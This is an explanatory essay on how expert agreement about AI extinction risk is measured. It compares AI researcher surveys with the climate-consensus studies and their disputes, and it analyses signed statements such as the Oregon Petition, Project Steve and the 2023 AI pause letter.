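# Measuring expert agreement on AI extinction risk

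## What does it mean for experts to agree about AI extinction risk?

Expert opinion on AI extinction risk consists of judgements by AI researchers, forecasters and people in neighbouring fields about whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, meaning the death of all humans. Nobody could study that event after it happened, so governments and journalists rely heavily on these judgements, and several research groups now collect them. Many survey questions pair extinction with disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future.

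The evidence comes from four kinds of instrument. A signed statement is a text to which people publicly put their names. A survey is a set of questions sent to everyone on a list, with a count of the answers returned. A forecasting panel is a chosen group whose members give numerical probabilities, often more than once. A literature count is a tally of published papers by the position each takes, a method best known from climate science.

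Two of the largest surveys seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, wrote about the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continues "Our survey suggests not".

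Both findings can be true, even of the same people. The 5% is the median researcher's probability, while the 3% is the share of researchers who worry about this more than anything else. A homeowner may put the chance of a serious fire at a few per cent and insure against it every year, yet worry more about the roof. Karanam's "not" is right about top worries, but it doesn't follow that the other 97% are unconcerned, because the question allowed them to name only one worry.

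### Four propositions

The claim that experts agree about AI extinction risk may refer to any of four propositions: that extinction from AI is possible; that its probability exceeds some threshold, say 10%; that reducing it should be a priority; or that a given policy, such as a pause in development, should be adopted. The second entails the first, but each proposition after the first requires premises that the previous one doesn't supply, so a researcher can accept one without accepting the next.

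The easiest claim to agree with is that AI could possibly cause human extinction. People who put the chance at one in a million and people who put it at nine in ten both accept it. IFLScience reported the ESPAI results under a headline about "a chance" that AI could destroy humanity. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a similar claim about loss of control, which he called "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such weak claims are still useful because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods makes the fair point that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to refute that assumption.

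A threshold claim needs a number, an event, a period and a condition, and it often reaches the public with one of them missing. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts who answered anonymously over three rounds and judged there to be at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a hurried reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean extinction will misread the result. The condition also matters, because the experts put 18 of 24 risk categories above 10% if nobody acts to reduce the risks, but only five with pragmatic mitigations in place.

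Some statements about AI risk don't include a probability. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. This specifies an event and a rough period, but a reader who thinks the chance is 1% and a reader who thinks it is 40% could both agree with it. The researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) did give a probability for extinction itself, but it is one person's estimate.

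How much priority people give to AI extinction risk depends on more than how likely they think extinction is. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, and some people would rank the problem near the top for that reason. Someone who puts the chance at 30% may still give it low priority because they think nothing anyone does now will help. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many leading AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023, is only about priority. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a probability or proposing a policy. People also don't need expertise to agree with it, and pollsters have used the same sentence as a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American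 voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll.

In ESPAI, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. (*Katja Grace*, TIME's profile of the survey's lead author, overstated this by saying that researchers "all agree".) The survey's definition of that research included work on making models interpretable and policy research on AI's public benefits, so a respondent who dismissed the risk of extinction could still consistently answer "more". The survey also asked about the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an advanced AI to do what people want and not merely what they literally asked for. Just over half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not, in general, think working on it today was more valuable than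 working on other problems in AI.

Experts can hold views on AI risk that sound opposed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares total 120%, so if everyone answered both items, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention. The sample is small and probably drew in people interested in the subject, so it is a poor guide to the field as a whole, but the overlap still shows that the two views can coexist.

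Experts who agree about the risk may still disagree about policy. Grace and colleagues asked the same researchers whose median risk estimate was 5% what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed. In the UCL data, 5% of those who think artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who doubt it. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that the same individuals held both views, but it is evidence against inferring researchers' policy preferences from their worries.

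More recent evidence leans towards slowing down, though the propositions differ between reports. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The difference from ESPAI's 35% may reflect a large change of mind, but ESPAI asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, not whether they favoured a slowdown, and the respondents may also differ. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier development if the risks outran human oversight. Their letter, which Fortune (2026) quotes, asks the American government to support work on the tools for pacing progress, so someone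 could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet. The Trump administration's position, according to Axios, was that the United States can't pause because China won't, which an official could believe while accepting every probability in the surveys.

### Consensus and averages

Consensus means agreement by a large majority of a defined group on a defined proposition. Some ESPAI results meet this definition. For example, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

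The 5% median, by contrast, is the midpoint of a wide disagreement. The mean on the same question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Grace and colleagues sensibly concluded from the spread in answers about extremely bad outcomes that no strong evidence known to all experts makes such an outcome either certain or implausible.

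Averages also depend on choices that analysts make after the survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn ESPAI's answers about dates into one curve. Each respondent gives a few pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each respondent's pairs and then combines the distributions, and both steps require judgement. The extinction questions are simpler because each person gives a single number, but analysts still have to choose whether to use the median of 5% or the mean of 16.2% as the headline figure.

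Averages can still be useful, because the average of many noisy guesses can be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. But a group's average can be accurate even when its members agree about very little.

### One hundred invented answers

In this invented example, 100 AI researchers each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Twenty answer 0%, 25 answer 1%, 25 answer 5%, 15 answer 10%, 10 answer 30% and 5 answer 90%. Every headline in the table is true of these answers.

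| Figure | Where it comes from | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median: 5% | The 50th and 51st answers in order are both 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance of extinction |
| Mean: 10.5% | The answers add up to 1,050, divided by 100 | AI researchers put extinction risk above 10% on average |
| 80 give at least 1% | Everyone except the 20 who answered 0% | Four in five AI researchers think AI could end humanity |
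| 30 give at least 10% | 15 + 10 + 5 | Most AI researchers put extinction risk below 10% |
| 95 give less than 50% | Everyone except the five who answered 90% | AI researchers overwhelmingly expect humanity to survive AI |

The second and fourth headlines are both accurate, though they seem to conflict. They differ because the five researchers who answered 90% contribute 450 of the 1,050 points in the total. Without them, the mean drops to 6.3%, while the median stays at 5%. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but it can shift sharply when answers bunch on round numbers. If six of the researchers who answered 5% had answered 1%, the median would have fallen to 1%, and the mean only to 10.3%.

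By the definition above, the hundred researchers have a consensus both that extinction has at least a 1% chance (80 of them) and that it is less likely than not (95 of them). An advocate for regulation will quote the first claim and an opponent the second, but 75 of the researchers accept both. There is no consensus on 5%, because only a quarter of them gave that figure.

The same hundred people can also reproduce the puzzle about the two real surveys. Suppose each is asked what worries them most about AI, and three of the five who put the probability of extinction at 90% name extinction, while everyone else names misuse, jobs or false information. The median probability is still 5%, and extinction is the main worry of 3%, without anyone changing their mind between the questions.

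### Selection and framing artifacts

The example so far assumes that all hundred researchers answered and that each reported a settled belief. Real surveys meet neither condition. A selection artifact is a result that reflects who was invited, who answered or who signed, rather than what the whole group believes. Suppose the 20 researchers at 0% think the question silly and ignore it. The remaining 80 all give at least a 1% chance, and the mean rises to 13.1%. The median is still 5%, so the distortion depends on which figure one quotes. Signed statements are even more selective. If a statement puts the risk at one in ten or more, and the 30 researchers who agree all sign it, the signatories are unanimous, but the list leaves out the other 70 researchers.

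A framing artifact is a result that comes from a survey's wording, answer format, question order or definitions rather than from respondents' settled beliefs. In ESPAI's combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it is hard to explain the gap of nearly 70 years by what respondents believe about AI. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect, but allow that respondents may have understood the two questions differently.

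A survey's framing can cause selection bias if people decline to answer because they object to the questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take ESPAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read through the questions, judged that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined to take part. One refusal would not noticeably change a median of thousands of answers, but the answers alone can't show whether many others declined for the same reason.

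## How was scientific agreement on climate change measured, and what did the disputes teach?

Climate researchers ran into problems of selection and framing long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction. Since 2004, several teams have counted papers, sent out questionnaires and compared publication records to find out what share of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. The best-known figure is 97%, and most of the studies came out near it. But they didn't all measure agreement with the same proposition or calculate the percentage from the same total, and critics have attacked them on both points.

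### The first counts

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes tested whether official reports on climate science had played down dissent. She analysed the abstracts (opening summaries) of 928 research papers published between 1993 and 2003. According to the website Skeptical Science, she classed 75% as agreeing that humans are changing the climate, 25% as taking no position and none as disagreeing.

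Oreskes's 75% depended on what she counted as agreement. She included papers about the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, assuming that such papers take the human cause for granted. A team led by John Cook, who runs Skeptical Science, later rated almost the same papers under stricter rules. They found that only 28% endorsed human-caused warming and 72% took no position. Like Oreskes, they found no rejections.

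An abstract shows what a paper's authors chose to write, which may differ from what they believe. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman therefore asked scientists directly, in a survey published in 2009. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists, most of them at American institutions, and 3,146 (30.7%) answered. Of these, 82% agreed that human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures.

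The 97% from this survey describes a much smaller group, the 79 people who gave climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of these, 77 answered the question about human activity and 75 said yes. If those 77 were a random sample of all such specialists, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to above 99%. Agreement was far lower in some neighbouring fields, at 47% among economic geologists (48 of 103), who study mineral and fuel deposits, and 64% among meteorologists (23 of 36).

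*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) classified 1,372 researchers by the documents they had publicly put their names to, rather than by surveying them. The convinced group had signed statements calling for action on climate change or had helped write the physical science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The unconvinced group had signed statements or petitions against the mainstream view. The study then compared the two groups' publications and citations. About 97% of the leading researchers were in the convinced group, as were all but one of the top fifty.

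Anderegg and colleagues assumed that every IPCC author was convinced, though only 117 of the 619 had also signed one of the supporting statements. They got similar results when they used signatures alone, so the assumption probably did little harm. Their method doesn't cover scientists who neither signed a statement nor worked for the IPCC, and they pointed to the Doran survey to fill that gap.

### One set of abstracts, many percentages

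Cook's team published the most famous count in 2013. They searched a database for papers on "global climate change" or "global warming" from 1991 to 2011 and kept 11,944 abstracts. Twenty-four volunteers from Skeptical Science read them without seeing the authors' names. Two volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from 1 (an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming) through 4 (no position) to 7 (an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it).

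They recorded 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections, 40 statements of uncertainty and 7,930 abstracts with no position. The endorsements make up 97.1% of the 4,014 abstracts left after excluding those with no position, and 32.6% of all 11,944. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) later published the count for each level of the scale in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, and the percentage changes much more when those counts are used.

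| Result | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | Endorsements among abstracts with any position, including uncertainty |
| 32.6% | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | Endorsements among all abstracts |
| 97.6% | 986 ÷ 1,010 | Explicit endorsements among abstracts that explicitly endorse or reject |
| 87.7% | 64 ÷ 73 | Abstracts that make humans the main cause, among those that put a size on the human share |
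| 0.5% | 64 ÷ 11,944 | Abstracts that make humans the main cause, among all abstracts |

The 97.1% figure excludes two thirds of the material. That is reasonable if authors didn't mention the cause of warming because they took it for granted or had no room for it, but not if they had doubts about it.

As a check, Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own full papers on the same scale. About 14% replied, rating 2,142 papers. The volunteers had found a position in 37% of these papers' abstracts, while the authors found one in 64% of the full papers. Authors rated more than half of the papers that volunteers had classed as neutral or undecided as endorsements. Rejections also rose, from 12 to 39, so the share of endorsements among papers with a position was still 97.2%. This is good evidence that abstracts without a position seldom come from doubters. It is weaker support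 for the exact figure, because authors who disliked the project may have been less likely to reply.

Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016) argued in *Consensus on consensus* that if every paper that doesn't state the accepted theory counts as not endorsing it, then there is no consensus on plate tectonics either.

Counts of papers can also overstate agreement. In 2021 Mark Lynas and two co-authors drew 3,000 papers at random from more than 88,000 published since 2012, found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming, and put the consensus above 99% of all publications. They counted papers that took no position as part of the consensus. Cook's older abstracts also give 99% if counted this way, since only 118 of the 11,944 expressed rejection or uncertainty. The rise from 97% to 99% in the headlines is therefore not evidence that agreement grew.

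### The 0.3% consensus

The lowest figure in the dispute, 0.3%, comes from *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2013), which used Cook's data. Christopher Monckton, a co-author, explained the calculation in *The 0.3% “Consensus”*. Cook's team had marked 64 of 11,944 abstracts as explicitly supporting the claim that humans caused most of the warming since 1950. The critics rejected 23 of these, leaving 41, or 0.3% of the total.

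This divides the narrowest numerator by the widest denominator. The same method gives 0.08% for the opposite view, since only nine abstracts put the human share of warming below half, and it leaves the opinions of almost the entire field unknown. MarkR (2013), a member of Cook's team, replied in *How we discovered the 97% scientific consensus on man-made global warming* that hardly any papers about the atmosphere state that it isn't made of cheese. Their authors work as if it were made of air, and nobody considers the question open.

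But the critics had a fair complaint about the proposition. William Briggs, another co-author, objected that Cook's team had moved between three definitions of the consensus. Only the first level of the scale requires that humans be the main cause. Three quarters of the 3,896 endorsements are implicit, and many of the explicit ones only say that humans contribute. MarkR gives the example of a study of hot days in Japanese cities whose authors expect greenhouse gases to bring further warming. They very probably accept a human cause, but their abstract doesn't say that humans caused most of the warming. Yet MarkR also told the public that 97% of the studies with a position "said that recent warming is mostly man made", which is more than the ratings support. The authors' ratings of their own papers support that claim better, but still not fully. They put about 10% of their papers at the most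 explicit level, where the volunteers had put 0.8%.

A tweet in President Obama's name exaggerated the claim further, saying that 97% of scientists agree that climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous". Monckton objected with some justification, since nobody had rated the abstracts for danger. The 97% was also a share of papers, although the corresponding share of authors was close, at 98.4%. A stronger claim needs to be measured separately. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* used two messages, one saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening and the other saying that 88% agree that it constitutes a crisis.

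### Off-topic papers and doubtful ratings

The most detailed criticism came from an economist, Tol (2014), who wrote in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". But he thought that Cook's team had failed to demonstrate it, and that poor work would help those who call climate researchers incompetent. This worry was serious because fossil-fuel interests had already paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled.

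Tol first checked what Cook's search for "global climate change" had missed. He repeated it and got 13,458 papers, then dropped the word "global" and got 53,359, so the narrower phrase left out three quarters of the papers the wider one found. He also showed that Cook's sample had a different mix of disciplines from the wider literature, but he couldn't say in which direction this biased the result. Oreskes's count also used the narrower phrase, so it missed papers in the same way. Her essay first gave the phrase as "climate change", and Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) changed it to "global climate change".

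Tol's best argument is that most of the papers in the sample were about the effects of climate change or about policy. A paper on carbon taxes is no evidence about what warms the planet, because its author is a tax expert who has accepted the climatologists' conclusion. In papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of causes, Tol found that 93% to 94% of those with a position endorsed human-caused warming, compared with about 99% in papers on impacts and mitigation. He called Cook's result "a vote of confidence by the broader climate research literature" in the specialists who study causes, which seems right and also fits Oreskes's 75%. Endorsement appeared to rise over the years because papers on impacts and policy made up a growing share of the sample. Tol found no significant trend within either group of papers. His corrections for off-topic papers leave agreement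 at 90% to 94%, which is still a consensus by any ordinary standard.

The 91% figure usually quoted from Tol comes from a faulty calculation. The volunteers' first ratings of endorsement disagreed for a third of the abstracts. They discussed the disagreements and sent any that remained to a third person. Tol estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, and he corrected them as if errors followed the same pattern at every level of the scale. Cook and colleagues showed how this affects the 7,970 abstracts in the middle of the scale (7,930 with no position and 40 uncertain). An error rate of 6.7% means about 534 mistakes, and Tol's assumption turns 55% of those, about 293 abstracts, into rejections of human-caused warming. The volunteers had found only 78 rejections in the whole collection. In the actual corrections, 1.8% of the disputed no-position abstracts became rejections,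 a rate that would add about ten. With the observed rates, agreement stays within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

Tol also found that 63% of the volunteers' ratings differed from the authors', and he took this as proof that the data were invalid. But the volunteers rated abstracts while the authors rated full papers, so differences were to be expected, and most were cases where the paper took a position and the abstract did not. Only 0.7% of the papers were rated as endorsement by one group and rejection by the other.

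His complaint about access to the data is harder to dismiss. Tol asked which volunteer had rated each abstract and when, so that he could test for fatigue and for raters who leaned one way. Cook's team refused because the information could have identified volunteers who had been promised anonymity under the University of Queensland's ethics rules. Tol objected again in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) that nobody had tested for systematic differences between raters. The volunteers came from a website that argues for the consensus view, and Cook hoped that the result would move the public towards action, as Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* describes. None of this shows that the ratings were slanted. The best defence against the suspicion is the ratings that authors gave their own papers, because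 the volunteers played no part in them.

### When scientists answer "I don't know"

Surveys have a version of the no-position problem too. *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) asked scientists how much of recent warming comes from greenhouse gases. PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey, reports that about 6,550 people were invited and 1,868 answered the first question.

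The survey asked respondents about the role of greenhouse gases twice, once for a numerical range and once for a judgement in words. Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus*, explained that 66% of all respondents agreed on the numerical question that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause, and 83% agreed on the verbal one. Most of this gap came from respondents who gave an answer such as "unknown" or "I do not know", who made up 22% on the numerical question but only 4% on the verbal one. Without them, agreement was about 85% and 86%, respectively.

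The survey's headline figure was 90%, the average across both questions for respondents with more than ten climate papers, again excluding undetermined answers. One blogger got 43% to 47% by counting only those who had also stated how confident they were. Verheggen replied by asking what would have happened if the survey had made respondents choose the greenhouse share from a list running from -200% to 200% in one-point steps. He argued that nearly everyone would have picked "I don't know", and the critics' method would have put the consensus at a few per cent.

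The thought experiment shows that a hard question can make agreement look weak, but leaving out the undetermined answers isn't always right. A scientist who answers "unknown" may sincerely hold the position that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Verheggen had evidence that this was uncommon in his survey, since 100 of the 129 people who explained an undetermined answer said that the question was difficult. Researchers who don't have such comments should publish the percentage both with and without the undetermined group.

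### Expertise and circularity

Agreement on climate change rises with expertise in nearly every study. In the Doran survey, 82% of all respondents agreed, compared with 97% of the publishing specialists. Krista Myers and colleagues repeated that survey ten years later with a stronger claim, that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. About 91% of the Earth scientists agreed, as did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts and all of those with at least 20 recent papers on the subject.

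The simplest explanation is that people who know the evidence better find it convincing. But researchers also choose their fields. Tol points out that someone who doubts human-caused warming is unlikely to spend a career studying its effects, so the specialists may have accepted it before they entered the field. Critics go further and call the measure circular. If journals reject dissenting papers, dissenters publish less and rank lower by number of publications, and their low rank is then used as proof that real experts agree.

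Anderegg and colleagues replied that they had taken their counts from Google Scholar, which also indexes journals open to sceptical papers. They also cited a comparison that didn't rely on publication records. In a sample of the unconvinced researchers, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% in a sample of mainstream climate researchers. Nearly half of the remaining sceptics worked on geology. The two groups therefore differed in training, so suppression by journals can't fully explain their different publication records. Doubters may still have avoided the field in the first place.

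Counting more experts can't break the circle, however one ranks them. In climate science the way out was to look at what the experts had studied. Anderegg and colleagues note that physicists understood the greenhouse effect long before anyone used statistics to detect human influence on the climate. Oreskes recounts in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that by 1995 the IPCC had concluded there was strong scientific evidence of a human effect on the global climate. An outsider who suspects the experts of groupthink can check the temperature record and the physics.

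The expertise gradient also affects which studies a reader should compare. Tol argued in 2016 that 97% was an outlier among consensus estimates. Skeptical Science's *It's settled* objects that he got this result by using subgroups of earlier surveys, such as the separate professions in Doran's. Those subgroups belong in a comparison of what Earth scientists in general think, but not in one limited to publishing climate scientists. For publishing climate scientists, *Consensus on consensus* reports 90% to 100% agreement across six studies.

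That paper calls the six studies independent, which is only partly true. Cook co-authored Verheggen's survey. PBL drew about 6,000 of the names on its list from papers with the same keywords and years as Cook's abstract count, and about 2,000 more from a database built by Jim Prall, one of Anderegg's co-authors. The overlap matters less than it might because the studies used different methods, so a mistake in reading abstracts would not reappear in a questionnaire. The survey also deliberately included about 200 signatories of statements against mainstream climate science, who made up almost 5% of its respondents. However, an omission from the shared lists would still affect both the abstract count and the survey.

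### What carries over to AI

Surveys of AI researchers can have the same problem with the denominator. The UCL survey's 3% for existential risk, like the 0.3% of Legates and colleagues, is the number of people who volunteered one particular answer divided by the total, so it doesn't measure the share who take extinction seriously.

Undetermined answers deserve more attention in AI surveys than they got in climate surveys. A climate scientist who couldn't estimate how much of the warming greenhouse gases had caused could often still say that they were the main cause. But an AI researcher who can't estimate the probability of extinction may have no settled view at all. Leaving undetermined answers out of the total did little harm in Verheggen's survey, but in an AI survey it could make a divided or undecided field look much surer than it is.

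The climate studies also show how easily people can cite a figure for a stronger claim than the one researchers measured. Doran's respondents agreed that human activity was a significant factor, Cook's volunteers mostly recorded that a paper assumed some human cause, and the tweet added that climate change is dangerous. ESPAI's main question covers either extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so a headline that gives its 5% median as the risk of extinction alone will be wrong if many respondents think disempowerment is more likely.

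Using several methods helps only if their weaknesses differ. Counting abstracts added something to the climate surveys because it didn't require anyone to answer a questionnaire, but it would add little for AI extinction. Suppose volunteers rated 10,000 machine-learning papers, 100 of the papers took a position on extinction, and 90 of those treated it as a serious risk. Cook's method would give 90% agreement and his critics' method 0.9%, and neither figure would be good evidence of what AI researchers believe.

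The 9,900 papers that took no position would be uninformative. A climate paper on heatwaves may leave out the cause of warming because its author regards it as settled, but a paper on image compression leaves out human extinction because it is irrelevant to the topic. Asking authors to rate their own papers, which recovered much of Cook's missing material, would mostly confirm that these papers took no position. The 100 papers that did take one would suffer more from the self-selection that Tol described, because a researcher who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to write a paper about it. The rating scale does not fit either. Whether humans caused most of the warming can be treated as a yes-or-no question, but a paper that puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one that puts it at 50% might both count as endorsing a serious risk.

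Bedford and Cook argued in *Agnotology, Scientific Consensus, and the Teaching and Learning of Climate Change* (2013) that an overwhelming consensus raises confidence in the experts' conclusions. That inference is reasonable for climate attribution, because the experts were explaining warming that had already happened and could test their models against measurements. Human extinction from AI has no past cases. Many papers on it could rest on the same few untested arguments, but a count would treat each paper as separate support.

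## What does a signed statement show?

AI researchers seldom write papers about extinction, but many have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. A long list of names looks like a count of believers. Its length depends on four quantities multiplied together:

Signatures = N × p × a × s

The number of signatures is N × p × a × s, where N is the number of people eligible to sign, p is the share of them who agree with the text, a is the share of those who agree whom the organisers reach, and s is the share of those reached who sign. If 10,000 people are eligible and 1,000 sign, it could be that only 10% agree (p = 0.1), and the organisers reached all of them and all signed. It could also be that 80% agree, the organisers reached a quarter of those, and half of the people they reached signed (a × s = 0.125). The same 1,000 signatures could therefore come from a field that mostly rejects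 the statement or from one with a consensus in favour of it.

We would learn more from a survey with 1,000 favourable answers than from a statement with 1,000 signatures, because the researchers would also report the unfavourable answers and the response rate. Organisers of statements rarely publish how many people declined to sign. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about how an employer would react, or never opened the email.

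A list of signatures can set a lower bound on p. If the names are real, the signers are eligible and they agree with the text, then p is at least the number of signatures divided by N, which is 10% in the example. That is enough to refute a claim that hardly anyone holds the view. The list sets no upper bound on p, and each of the three conditions can fail.

### The Oregon Petition and Project Steve

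In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private body run by the chemist Arthur Robinson, began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. According to the petition, there was no convincing evidence that these gases were causing, or would in the foreseeable future cause, catastrophic heating. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote the cover letter. The academy held a press conference to disown the mailing, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. The institute eventually collected 31,487 names, and opponents of climate policy have cited the petition ever since as proof that scientists are divided.

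Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field could sign the petition, according to Snopes. About 9,000 signers had doctorates, most of them in engineering. DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* (2009) reports 39 signers in climatology and 113 in atmospheric science, based on the organisers' own breakdown by field.

Such loose eligibility makes N very large. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* counts 10.6 million Americans who had earned a qualifying degree since 1970, which puts the floor at about 0.3%. Scholars and Rogues (2015) used the 7.2 million people working in the eligible fields and still got less than 0.5%.

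Both sources conclude that the signers are a tiny minority. They are a tiny share of the 10.6 million graduates eligible to sign, but more may have agreed with them, because most of those graduates may never have received a petition card. Treating everyone who didn't sign as an opponent repeats the mistake behind the claim of a 0.3% climate consensus. A better reply to the petition is that if 97% of the eligible graduates accepted the mainstream view, the other 3% would still number 318,000, ten times as many people as signed. The petition is therefore compatible with both overwhelming agreement and an even split, which the surveys of climate scientists can distinguish.

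The wording is also a problem. The petition denied evidence of *catastrophic* heating, so a scientist who thought humans were warming the planet moderately could honestly sign it. Even a complete list of everyone who agreed with it could therefore have included people who accepted human-caused warming.

Pranksters also added false signatures, including Charles Darwin, a member of the Spice Girls and characters from Star Wars. DeSmog's *Oregon Petition* quotes Robinson as saying that with thousands of signatures arriving "there's no way of filtering out a fake". These few names make no difference to a total of 31,487, but they suggest that a less obvious false name would also have got through.

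Project Steve parodies this kind of list. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, began publishing the names of scientists who doubted that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life. The list later passed 1,000 names. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could sign. About 1% of Americans have such a name, and more than 1,400 Steves have signed.

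A scientist's first name has almost nothing to do with their view of evolution, so p should be about the same among Steves as among other scientists, while N is a hundred times smaller. If scientists with other names had signed at the same rate, the list would have about 140,000 names. By the same reasoning, a list of 1,000 dissenters should contain about ten Steves.

But the figure of 140,000 also depends on a and s, which may be unusually high for Project Steve. Scientists called Steve have probably heard about it from amused colleagues, and signing is fun. The project shows that a thousand names can come from a very small part of a large profession. To measure that part, the organisers would have to run a survey that listed every eligible Steve and recorded who refused.

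### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its main demand was for "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the companies refused, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The dangers it listed included propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace us. It doesn't use the word "extinction" or give any probabilities.

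Anyone could sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that the other signers had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that hundreds of them were leading researchers and industry figures whom the institute had approached personally weeks before publication. The early signers were therefore largely people the institute knew how to reach.

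The letter's signature checks failed at first. The letter spread on social media before its planned release, and people added false names. Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that an officer of the institute confirmed that the signatures of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were fake. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also lists among the fakes Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute removed the fakes it found, tightened its process and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at more than 50,000 signatures after two months, while the institute's page shows 31,810. The discrepancy matters little here because neither total can be converted to a percentage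 without a defined population.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT, 143 people in total. Thirty-seven replied (26%), and 21 of those gave interviews.

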